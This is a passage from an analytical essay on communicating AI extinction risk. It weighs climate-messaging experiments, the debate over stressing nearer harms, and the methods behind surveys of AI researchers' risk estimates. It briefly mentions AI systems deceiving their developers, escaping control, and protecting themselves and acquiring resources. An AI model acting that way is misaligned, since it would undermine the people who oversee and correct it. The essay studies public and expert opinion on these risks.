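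Ranney also worked on the four studies that Taube and colleagues ran themselves, but their results are less encouraging. In one, 178 people, nearly all of them German speakers, read the 400 words, a simpler version built around a greenhouse, or an unrelated text. Those who read the original scored about twice as high on knowledge as those who read the unrelated text, but the two groups' acceptance was almost identical, at 7.00 and 6.97 out of 9. The study was too small to rule out a gain of the size that Ranney and Clark had found. In the next, 219 people watched a video about the mechanism, a video about the consequences of climate change in Germany and Bangladesh, or no video. Acceptance rose by 0.20 points after the first video and 0.21 after the second. Both videos made it clear that humans are largely responsible for climate change, which may have been enough to raise acceptance.

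Unlike these experiments, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Go-Eun Kim, University of Missouri, 2025) compared an explanation with expert testimony, in an experiment with 1,435 Americans. Most of them read an article predicting that rising seas would flood parts of Miami Beach almost daily by the end of the century. One version quoted scientists and named institutions that supported the forecast. The other explained why seas rise, how tide gauges and satellites measure them, and how computer models turn the measurements into forecasts. Kim calls showing how researchers reached a conclusion *evidence transparency*. A control group read about Nobel Prize winners.

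The explanation beat the testimony by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale of agreement with the forecast. Compared with the control group, the two articles together raised agreement by 0.81 points. Since equal numbers read each version, the testimony must have added about 0.7 points and the explanation about 0.9. The article full of expert names therefore had almost four fifths of the effect of the one that explained the science. (Some of this came simply from reading the forecast, which both versions contained.)

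The explanation's advantage was largest among people with low trust in scientists, at 0.31 points, and disappeared among those with high trust. Its readers were less likely to feel that the article was trying to manipulate them or make a decision for them, and this accounted for the advantage. They didn't find the explanation significantly more credible.

The result about distrustful readers may not hold up, however. *Persuading climate skeptics with facts* (Kim and Liu, 2024), a preregistered experiment by a different Kim, compared a causal explanation with the message that 97% of scientists agree. The explanation was again slightly more effective among the 3,007 Americans tested, but the paper reports that those with no trust in climate scientists responded better to the consensus message. The two studies measured trust differently, and only the Missouri article described scientists' methods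 in detail, so it is hard to say which result would carry over to AI.

Neither experiment found that the advantage extended to support for policies. In Missouri, readers of the Miami articles were no more supportive of climate policies than people who had read about the Nobel Prize. Kim suggests this was because the articles never explained how any policy would reduce the flooding. If so, the argument that people need a causal account to judge policies is incomplete, because they also need to hear how a policy would interrupt the causes.

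Being open about the evidence could also weaken a warning about AI. An article about sea level can describe tide gauges and satellites. An equally open article about AI researchers' 5% estimate would have to explain that the figure comes from educated guesses about machines nobody has built. Readers deserve to know that, but it might well make them less worried.

### Whether a specific scenario backfires

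People who prefer to leave the scenario out reply that any specific story gives listeners something to reject. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini sketches a story that some believers in doom might tell, in which AI systems gain control, decide they need more energy and replace all our farmland with solar panels, so everyone starves, "or something else that causes everyone to die". Readers can easily think of reasons why nobody would let solar panels cover every farm, and may conclude that extinction is a fantasy. They can easily forget the "something else", even though it may include most of the danger.

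Suppose AI could kill everyone in 20 separate ways, each with a probability of 0.25%. If no two can happen together, the total risk is 5%. A listener who hears about only one, and correctly judges it very unlikely, will underestimate the total risk by a factor of 20 if she thinks it is the only one. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* raises the related worry that arguments that assume too much may not match the danger that eventually arrives, leading people to pay less attention to it.

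People can also know that something will go badly without knowing how. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing but have no idea how it will happen. On this view, asking exactly how AI would cause extinction is like asking the beginner to predict the grandmaster's moves.

This is a good reason not to present one story as a forecast, but a causal account doesn't have to be a forecast. "A machine with a goal of its own could take over the things people need to live" covers the solar panel story and many others, and a listener who finds the solar panels silly can still accept it. The chess comparison also assumes a beginner who knows the rules and has seen how games end. Many people can't see how a computer program could hurt anyone at all, so they need at least one example.

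Leaving the scenario out can also draw objections. The post with the two-paragraph argument gave readers no story to reject, but its first critic complained about the omission. Details can also make a claim too convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a plain event that is part of it, although the story can't be more probable. A vivid scenario might frighten some listeners more than it should while putting others off. None of the climate experiments compared a general mechanism with a specific story, so they can't show which effect is larger. A speaker can reduce both risks by explaining the general mechanism first and then giving one example, while making clear that it is only one of many and unlikely to happen in just that way.

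## The case for talking about nearer harms instead

A warning of extinction is easier to judge when campaigners explain how AI could cause it. But some people think campaigners should talk about *nearer harms* instead, however many experts are worried about extinction and however clearly they explain why. Nearer harms are those that are already happening or that people expect soon, such as job losses, fraud and harm to children.

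Some campaigners who fear extinction want to talk about nearer harms instead because they think talking about jobs and children will win more support for laws that might prevent extinction. Some critics of the AI industry want the same because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. A speaker could accept either argument without accepting the other.

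### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the campaigners' case in the most detail, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause extinction, and ask why three years of prominent warnings, including the one-sentence statement of 2023, had not produced a mass movement. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses the media to raise public concern about AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper combines research with a campaign plan, and the research supports only some of the plan.

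Trippenbach and colleagues blame three features of human psychology, beginning with the wish to avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The experiments they cite did not test how people respond to such messages. In a 1989 experiment, judges who had just thought about their own deaths set much higher bail for a woman accused of prostitution. A 2024 experiment concerned attitudes to brands. The theory has also had trouble with replication. A project called Many Labs 4 repeated one of its classic experiments in 17 laboratories and did not find the effect.

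Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict that people will ignore warnings about AI. The judges became harsher towards something they already disapproved of, so the warnings might make people who already distrust AI companies more hostile to them. The paper's main example also involves a death, and that doesn't seem to have put people off. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too.

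The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. If AI's abilities doubled every year, they would be 1,024 times as great after ten years, but someone who expected the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict only 11 times. In a 1975 experiment, people asked to extend fast-growing series of numbers guessed far too low. The experiment wasn't about AI, but the same mistake could make scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself seem unrealistic. This barrier is a weaker objection to a consensus message, because a listener who hears what researchers believe doesn't have to extrapolate anything. If intuition is unreliable here, that is a reason to ask people who have done the calculation, although the paper notes that highly educated people make the mistake too.

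The third barrier is that nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Here the paper relies on the *self-reference effect*, which psychologists discovered in the 1970s. People remember a word better after considering whether it describes them than after considering, for example, what it means. The cited studies, which again had no connection to AI, measured memory and didn't test whether people believe a warning or act on it. A listener can also easily relate extinction to herself, since she and her children would be among the dead. But she lacks a familiar example of how it could happen, which a causal account might supply.

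Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI. The barriers are hypotheses about why the warnings failed, and the case for talking about nearer harms instead depends mostly on the paper's opinion data.

### What the public said about jobs, children and extinction

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about human relationships. Concern about jobs has remained common. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of American adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

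Yet the paper also reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. By that measure, this worry, the closest to extinction, is as common as the worries meant to replace it. The authors reply that it has not led people to do anything, citing searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low apart from a peak around the 2023 statement. They concede that search data are a limited guide to public concern, and their data stop in September 2025, a year before Coxon's warning.

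They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs came first, children also did very well, and extinction came last. The paper's abstract says that extinction was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth.

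This is better evidence than the psychology because it is about AI and compares the subjects directly. However, it shows which messages people prefer, not how much any of them achieves. If nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more motivating, it would win by a wide margin, even if an extinction message would get almost as many signatures. Nobody in the test had to sign anything. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for a campaign that hopes to turn fear of unemployment into demand for laws.

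Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one also mattered a great deal. One message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, respondents picked the mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Better messages about extinction might also do better. For jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than appeals to consensus. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on expert agreement, though it doesn't show how such an appeal would do for extinction.

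People who speak bluntly about extinction report a better reception. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares describes seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including through very distant contacts. Almost everyone thought the subject was important or was shocked, and most gave an endorsement. But these were well-connected people being asked for a favour by someone they knew, and the team's attempt to record the results "quickly devolved into chaos". The message test is much stronger evidence about the general public.

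### Advice that goes beyond the data

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with jobs, children and relationships. They recommend two groups as the easiest to mobilise: the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs, and the "World Guardians", who are older and more worried about society. Both groups came from a statistical analysis of answers to 15 survey questions. The survey can show that members of these groups already vote or protest more than others, but not that a campaign would get them to do so over AI.

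The paper also recommends using the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. It suggests that vivid stories such as Raine's can raise the political importance of AI "regardless of how common they may be", and accepts that they may lead people to overestimate how often these deaths happen. This may be good advice for persuading people, but it weakens the argument that a message about nearer harms is more honest, because a story that makes a rare event seem common misleads listeners just as an exaggerated count of worried researchers does.

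Campaigners who talked about nearer harms instead could still cite experts. Experts worry about many such harms, though *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no consensus on which matters most. When experts chose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 22% included disinformation.

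### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

Critics of the industry would object to talking about extinction even if it won more support than talking about jobs. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If everyone is discussing extinction, fewer people may notice that a bank's software discriminates against some of its customers.

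In June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps AI companies because it encourages investment, gives countries a reason to race each other, and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The week Coxon's warning spread, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) blames exaggerated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it is ready.

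AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, makes a more specific accusation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives drew attention to a much larger future harm. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement in a speech and then praised voluntary rules the companies had designed. Some months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

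This sequence of events doesn't show that the warning weakened the law, since companies also lobby against rules in industries where nobody talks about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds similar gaps throughout the argument. Critics who say extinction talk distracts by attracting investment, for example, would have to show that it caused the investment and that the investment drew attention away from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

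The actions of governments and donors in 2023 don't clearly support the critics either. At the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risks were related to extinction, roughly as the critics would predict. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice its previous grant. Nobody knows how much attention and money nearer harms would have received without the warnings.

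### An experimental test

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

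The headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms varied:

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
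| They would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this, only the 0.18 change was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, which would have supported the critics, narrowly missed significance and disappeared in the next experiment. People in all groups thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

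The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. They are also evidence against the prediction that most people will dismiss such warnings, since the headlines did change beliefs. They are weaker evidence about whether these dangers compete for limited attention, because survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose what goes into it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

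The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which cites the experiments, states the opposite expectation in its title, and there are good reasons for it. Someone who learns that developers can't reliably control a chatbot's conversations with children may find it easier to believe that they couldn't control a much more capable system. Outside audits of AI companies could also look for both kinds of danger.

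In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since any good system of regulation has to deal with both. Like Bengio, he thinks people should ignore a disaster this large only if they are almost certain it won't happen, so the burden of proof falls on the critics. That is a strong argument against telling governments to forget about extinction. It is weaker against campaigners who want to prevent extinction by talking about jobs, because they are only choosing what to say in public.

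### Laws that leave extinction risk untouched

Those campaigners need a way to get from laws about nearer harms to laws that make extinction less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a "spillover", in which anger about chatbots and suicide leads to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use these measures against larger dangers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. They admit that the public might instead settle for age limits on chatbots and lose interest.

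Laws designed for nearer harms can easily miss extinction risk. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't check whether a more capable system would deceive its developers. Rules that apply when a company releases a product would miss systems that it uses only internally. These include the systems that the employees who signed the July 2026 statement expect to automate AI research. A tax on companies that replace workers with AI might slow AI development a little, but it could just as well leave the most dangerous research unaffected.

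Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks this is the likely result. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that the measures needed to make advanced AI safe keep changing as the technology does, while a mass movement needs simple demands that stay the same. Politicians can then satisfy people who "want AI regulation" with laws that do little about catastrophic risks. People who joined because they dislike technology companies may also take over the movement and drop its original purpose. Leicht opposes building a popular movement around either nearer harms or extinction. He prefers small groups with a narrow cause of their own, such as artists concerned about copyright.

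Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes organisers who think this caution has already failed. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress will pass AI laws in any case, and that the groups that organise will shape them. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, said "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". They are probably right that a cause with few supporters can't dictate a law's contents. But supporters who have heard only about jobs have no reason to object when a bill protects jobs and does nothing about extinction.

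Campaigners who raise nearer harms because they fear extinction also risk looking dishonest. Leicht warns that officials already dismiss advice they can trace to major donors in AI safety, and could come to dismiss genuine public support too if they think those donors manufactured it. A campaign that talks about harm to children because its organisers fear extinction would be especially open to that charge. Organisers could avoid it by saying that they worry about both, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction wouldn't make listeners care less about the children.

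## What surveys of AI researchers show

Campaigners who warn the public about extinction often cite a number, usually from one series of surveys that Katja Grace has led since 2016. The surveys support some versions of the consensus message and contradict others. Much of the argument about them concerns the exact wording of the questions.

### The 2023 survey

The latest round with published results took place in October 2023 and is described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They defined an AI researcher as anyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In a small pilot, researchers replied much more often if they were paid, so the team offered everyone $50. About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the remaining people, 2,778 (15%) answered.

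Nearly all respondents answered a general question. They had to assume that *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day. They then divided a total probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

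Grace's team also gave each person, at random, one of three questions about the probability of an extinction-level outcome. The first version was about future advances in AI causing it, the second added "within the next 100 years", and the third was about human inability to control advanced AI causing it. A preprint of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives the most detailed results:

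| Question | People who answered | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause one within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes one | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

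The answers about losing control are oddly high. Losing control is only one way advances in AI could cause an extinction-level outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and some of the difference may be chance. But naming a cause may have made the outcome seem more probable, as added detail often does.

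A small shift in answers was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. When respondents estimated the danger from AI advances with no time limit, their median answer was 5% and 53% of them answered less than 10%, so at most about 3% can have answered between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in that range, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. That share only had to rise from 47% to 51%.

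### Why the mean is three times the median

For the question that 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, and a few very high answers can raise the mean well above it. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares them with answers from 241 AI models.

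Eleven imaginary researchers show how this works. Suppose they give these percentages:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40, 80

The median is 5%, the sixth of the eleven answers. The mean is 16.2% (178 ÷ 11), so both match the real survey. The two highest answers make up two thirds of the total. If the most pessimistic researcher changed her answer from 80% to 100%, the mean would rise to 18% and the median would stay the same.

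The median, 5%, describes a typical researcher's answer. The mean, 16.2%, is the right figure for a listener who wants a single probability and trusts every respondent equally. If the outcome is literal extinction, multiplying the world's population by the mean gives 1.3 billion expected deaths, compared with 400 million using the median. A listener who suspects that people who answer 80% or 100% haven't thought carefully should prefer the median. Saying that "researchers put the risk at 16%" without explaining which average it is would be misleading, because fewer than half of them gave an answer of 10% or more.

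On the general question, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. One in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. A typical respondent expected AI to turn out well but saw a small chance of disaster, a view that neither side of the public debate usually attributes to researchers.

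### Answers from three years ago

The general question has had a median of 5% in all three published rounds (2016, 2022 and 2023). Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, its mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The answers about extinction-level outcomes barely changed. Researchers did not become more worried over this period, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers brought forward the date by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047.

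Grace surveyed researchers again in 2024, but the results are very late. In an FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, she described them as "coming soon". People can bet play money on them in Manifold's prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), which resolves according to whether the median for the general question rises above 5%. Its creator extended the deadline in March 2026 because the results still weren't out. The November 2026 comparison with AI models still uses the 2023 answers.

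Anyone who tells the public what AI researchers "believe" is reporting what they believed in October 2023. Their views may have shifted in either direction since then. The drop between 2022 and 2023 shows that rapid progress in AI doesn't necessarily make researchers more pessimistic, so campaigners can't assume that the figure is higher now.

### The charge that only 4% answered

Mathias Sundin objected that only 162 people had answered the 2022 question behind Tristan Harris's claim. He added that they made up only 4% of the about 4,300 researchers Grace's team had contacted.

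The 4% figure is correct but makes the survey sound worse than it was. Of the people contacted, 17% took part, and the team gave each question to a random subset of them so it could ask more questions without making the survey too long. Grace says in AI Impacts' FAQ that this is a common misunderstanding. A random subset of respondents gives an unbiased picture of them all, just as a pollster can learn about a whole country from a thousand people.

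A subset of 162 makes the result less precise. If half of all respondents would have given at least 10%, a random sample of that size would usually put the share between 42% and 58%. The 2023 survey largely resolves this concern, since four times as many people answered the same question and 51% of them gave at least 10%.

A better criticism of the 2022 figure is that only 73% of those who started the survey finished it, and the questions about extinction-level outcomes came at the end. If people who thought the subject silly were more likely to leave early, the remaining answers would be too high. In 2023, 95% finished. Grace calculates that the median for that year would still be 5% in the worst case, where the 5% who left early and the 5% of the rest who skipped the question were the least worried.

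### The researchers who didn't reply

The 85% of researchers who never replied in 2023 are a more serious problem than the size of the subsets, because researchers worried about extinction may have been more likely to reply. Grace answers that 15% is a normal response rate for such a survey, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. This is a weak defence, because a survey with a normal response rate can still have an unrepresentative sample.

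Grace has better arguments on that point. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Grace also looked separately at people who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken part to warn about the risk. Their median estimate was also 5%.

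Safety specialists probably replied more often than other researchers, as Grace admits. She estimates how many there could be from the 10.3% of respondents who said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of such machines. If all of these people were specialists who gave high answers, removing them would lower the share of respondents who gave at least 5% to the general question from 58% to 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. The share who gave at least 10% to the question about losing control would fall from 51% to 46%. The median of 5% is therefore more secure than the claim about half of researchers.

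Nonresponse could still have raised the median. If 58% of the people who replied gave at least 5%, but only 48% of those who didn't reply would have, then slightly fewer than half of all the researchers contacted would give 5% or more, and the true median would be below 5%. Nobody would notice a difference that small between the two groups. In 2024 Grace invited people who turned down the survey to say why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said one reason was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

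Some groups also replied less often than others. Women, who make up about a tenth of these researchers, replied at two thirds of the usual rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher probabilities of an extinction-level outcome, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more alarming. None of this suggests that the sample is badly skewed, but it doesn't justify treating 5% as an exact measurement of the field's opinion.

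### Whether the questions were leading

Tim van Erven complained in Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, focuses on existential risk. They say that Grace's team treated respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.

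The general question makes people assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so even a researcher who thinks nobody will ever build it has to say how likely it is to be extremely bad. This assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results, because more people gave at least 10% in answer to the other three questions, which don't include it, than to the general one.

As further precautions, Grace's team tested the questions on researchers who thought aloud while answering, and asked half of the respondents about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before mentioning extinction. They also used several wordings to see whether the answers would change. The answers about extinction were fairly stable, but elsewhere in the survey small differences in the questions had large effects. Respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every *task* better than people by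 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

All four wordings, however, mention human extinction and ask for a number, so comparing them can't show what researchers would say if the questionnaire didn't bring up extinction. Someone who has never considered the idea may write 5% to be polite or cautious, and would have written something similar about any disaster the questionnaire named. Grace's precautions don't address this part of van Erven's criticism.

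The experiment by Karger and colleagues raised the suspicion that people who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of 1%. Grace thinks many of the answers of 0% and 1% probably do stand for tiny fractions. But this doesn't affect the median, because an answer of 1% is below it whether the person meant 1% or one in a billion. The median would fall only if people who wrote 5% or more also meant something tiny.

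### A survey about researchers' main worry

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers with the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% gave an answer that the team classified as existential risk, such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). More people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk.

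This result is consistent with Grace's survey. A researcher might be 90% sure that AI will flood the internet with false information and see a 5% chance that it will cause extinction. If someone asked for her main worry, she might well name the false information, even though she expects to live through it. If every researcher were like her, Grace would report a median of 5%, and O'Donovan and colleagues would report that nobody's main worry was extinction.

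Grace's respondents ranked the dangers similarly. When they rated how much concern various possibilities deserved over the next thirty years, 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, 79% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% about dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses. Both surveys suggest that researchers most often worry about nearer harms.

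The figure of 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, and some of the other categories overlap with fears about extinction:

| Category | Share of answers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Relying on AI for ever more important decisions without knowing that it shares our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI taking over |
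| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Artificial general intelligence |
| Safety | 1.6% | Artificial general intelligence arriving before we are ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans eventually losing their power to AI |

Together these come to 12%, though the true total is lower if some answers fell into more than one category, and not everyone who wrote about control was thinking of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly combine four categories of harmful or careless use to get nearly 25%. If that is reasonable, so is saying that between 3% and 12% of researchers, still a small minority, worried most about losing control of advanced AI or something worse.

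The survey's results do not support the conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (usually taken to mean AI that can do most things a person can do) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Naming misinformation as a main worry is weak evidence of what a researcher thinks AI will eventually be able to do.

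Even so, the UCL survey is awkward for campaigners. If half of researchers really believed there was a 10% chance of everyone dying, one would expect more than a few per cent to mention it first. Whether or not they believe the numbers they gave Grace, there is much less support for the message that researchers are alarmed about extinction than for the message that they consider it possible.

### How the two surveys compare

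| | AI Impacts survey | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Who counted as an AI researcher | People who published at one of six leading venues in 2022 | People who posted a paper in one of four AI categories of an online archive between 2020 and early 2024 |
| People invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| People in the results | 2,778 | 4,260 |
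| What they said about extinction | How probable it is | Whether it is their main worry |

The UCL sample is larger and broader. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and 17% of the respondents work in low- and middle-income countries. This breadth makes it better for learning about everyone who works with AI but worse for learning what people who develop the technology think, although three quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI.

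Grace's survey had a higher response rate than O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for theirs, while Grace gives it as 4%. Both figures are correct, since 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, 5.3% completed it, and 4.3% were included in the results after the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The closest comparable figure for Grace's survey is 14%, the share of people her emails could have reached who completed it. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were probably not typical of the field. They also didn't pay participants, and they say much less than Grace about how respondents differed from nonrespondents.

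So Grace's survey better shows how likely researchers think extinction is, while the UCL survey better shows what they are thinking about. A reporter who cites only one can make the field look either very frightened or unconcerned.

### Other surveys of researchers

Grace and colleagues list several other surveys, whose results vary a great deal. In 2019, 524 researchers from two of the same conferences divided 100% among the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was only 2%. This is perhaps the best reason not to treat 5% as a fixed figure for the field. In a 2022 survey of 327 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, only 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. However, only about 5% of the people in that field took part, and some people may not consider a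 one-in-twenty chance "plausible".

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to look the arguments up. The sample is small, and someone can think researchers should be concerned about a risk while also thinking it very unlikely.

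More recent numbers can sound much worse than Grace's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. But a "catastrophic" outcome there could be a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. That would leave nearly everyone alive, so quoting this figure in a message about extinction would seriously mislead people.

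### Five wordings of the message

Speakers can choose among many ways of summarising these surveys in a sentence. Five common ones differ greatly in accuracy:

| Wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most AI researchers believe AI will end the world | False |
| Most AI researchers believe AI could end the world | Probably true, but vague |
| Half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of human extinction | Close, but too strong |
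| There is a broad consensus among AI researchers that AI threatens humanity | Not supported |
| The median researcher gave about a 5% chance | Accurate once it is clear what the 5% refers to |

The claim that most researchers think AI *will* end the world is far from true. A researcher who thought so would put the probability above 50%, but the highest median for any of the four questions was 10%. The claim also misrepresents the mood of the field, since two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

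Changing "will" to "could" makes the sentence defensible. In 2023, 58% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. However, most of the computational linguists rejected the idea that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible this century, so the sentence is true only if "could" covers quite small chances. A listener may reasonably take "could" to mean a larger chance.

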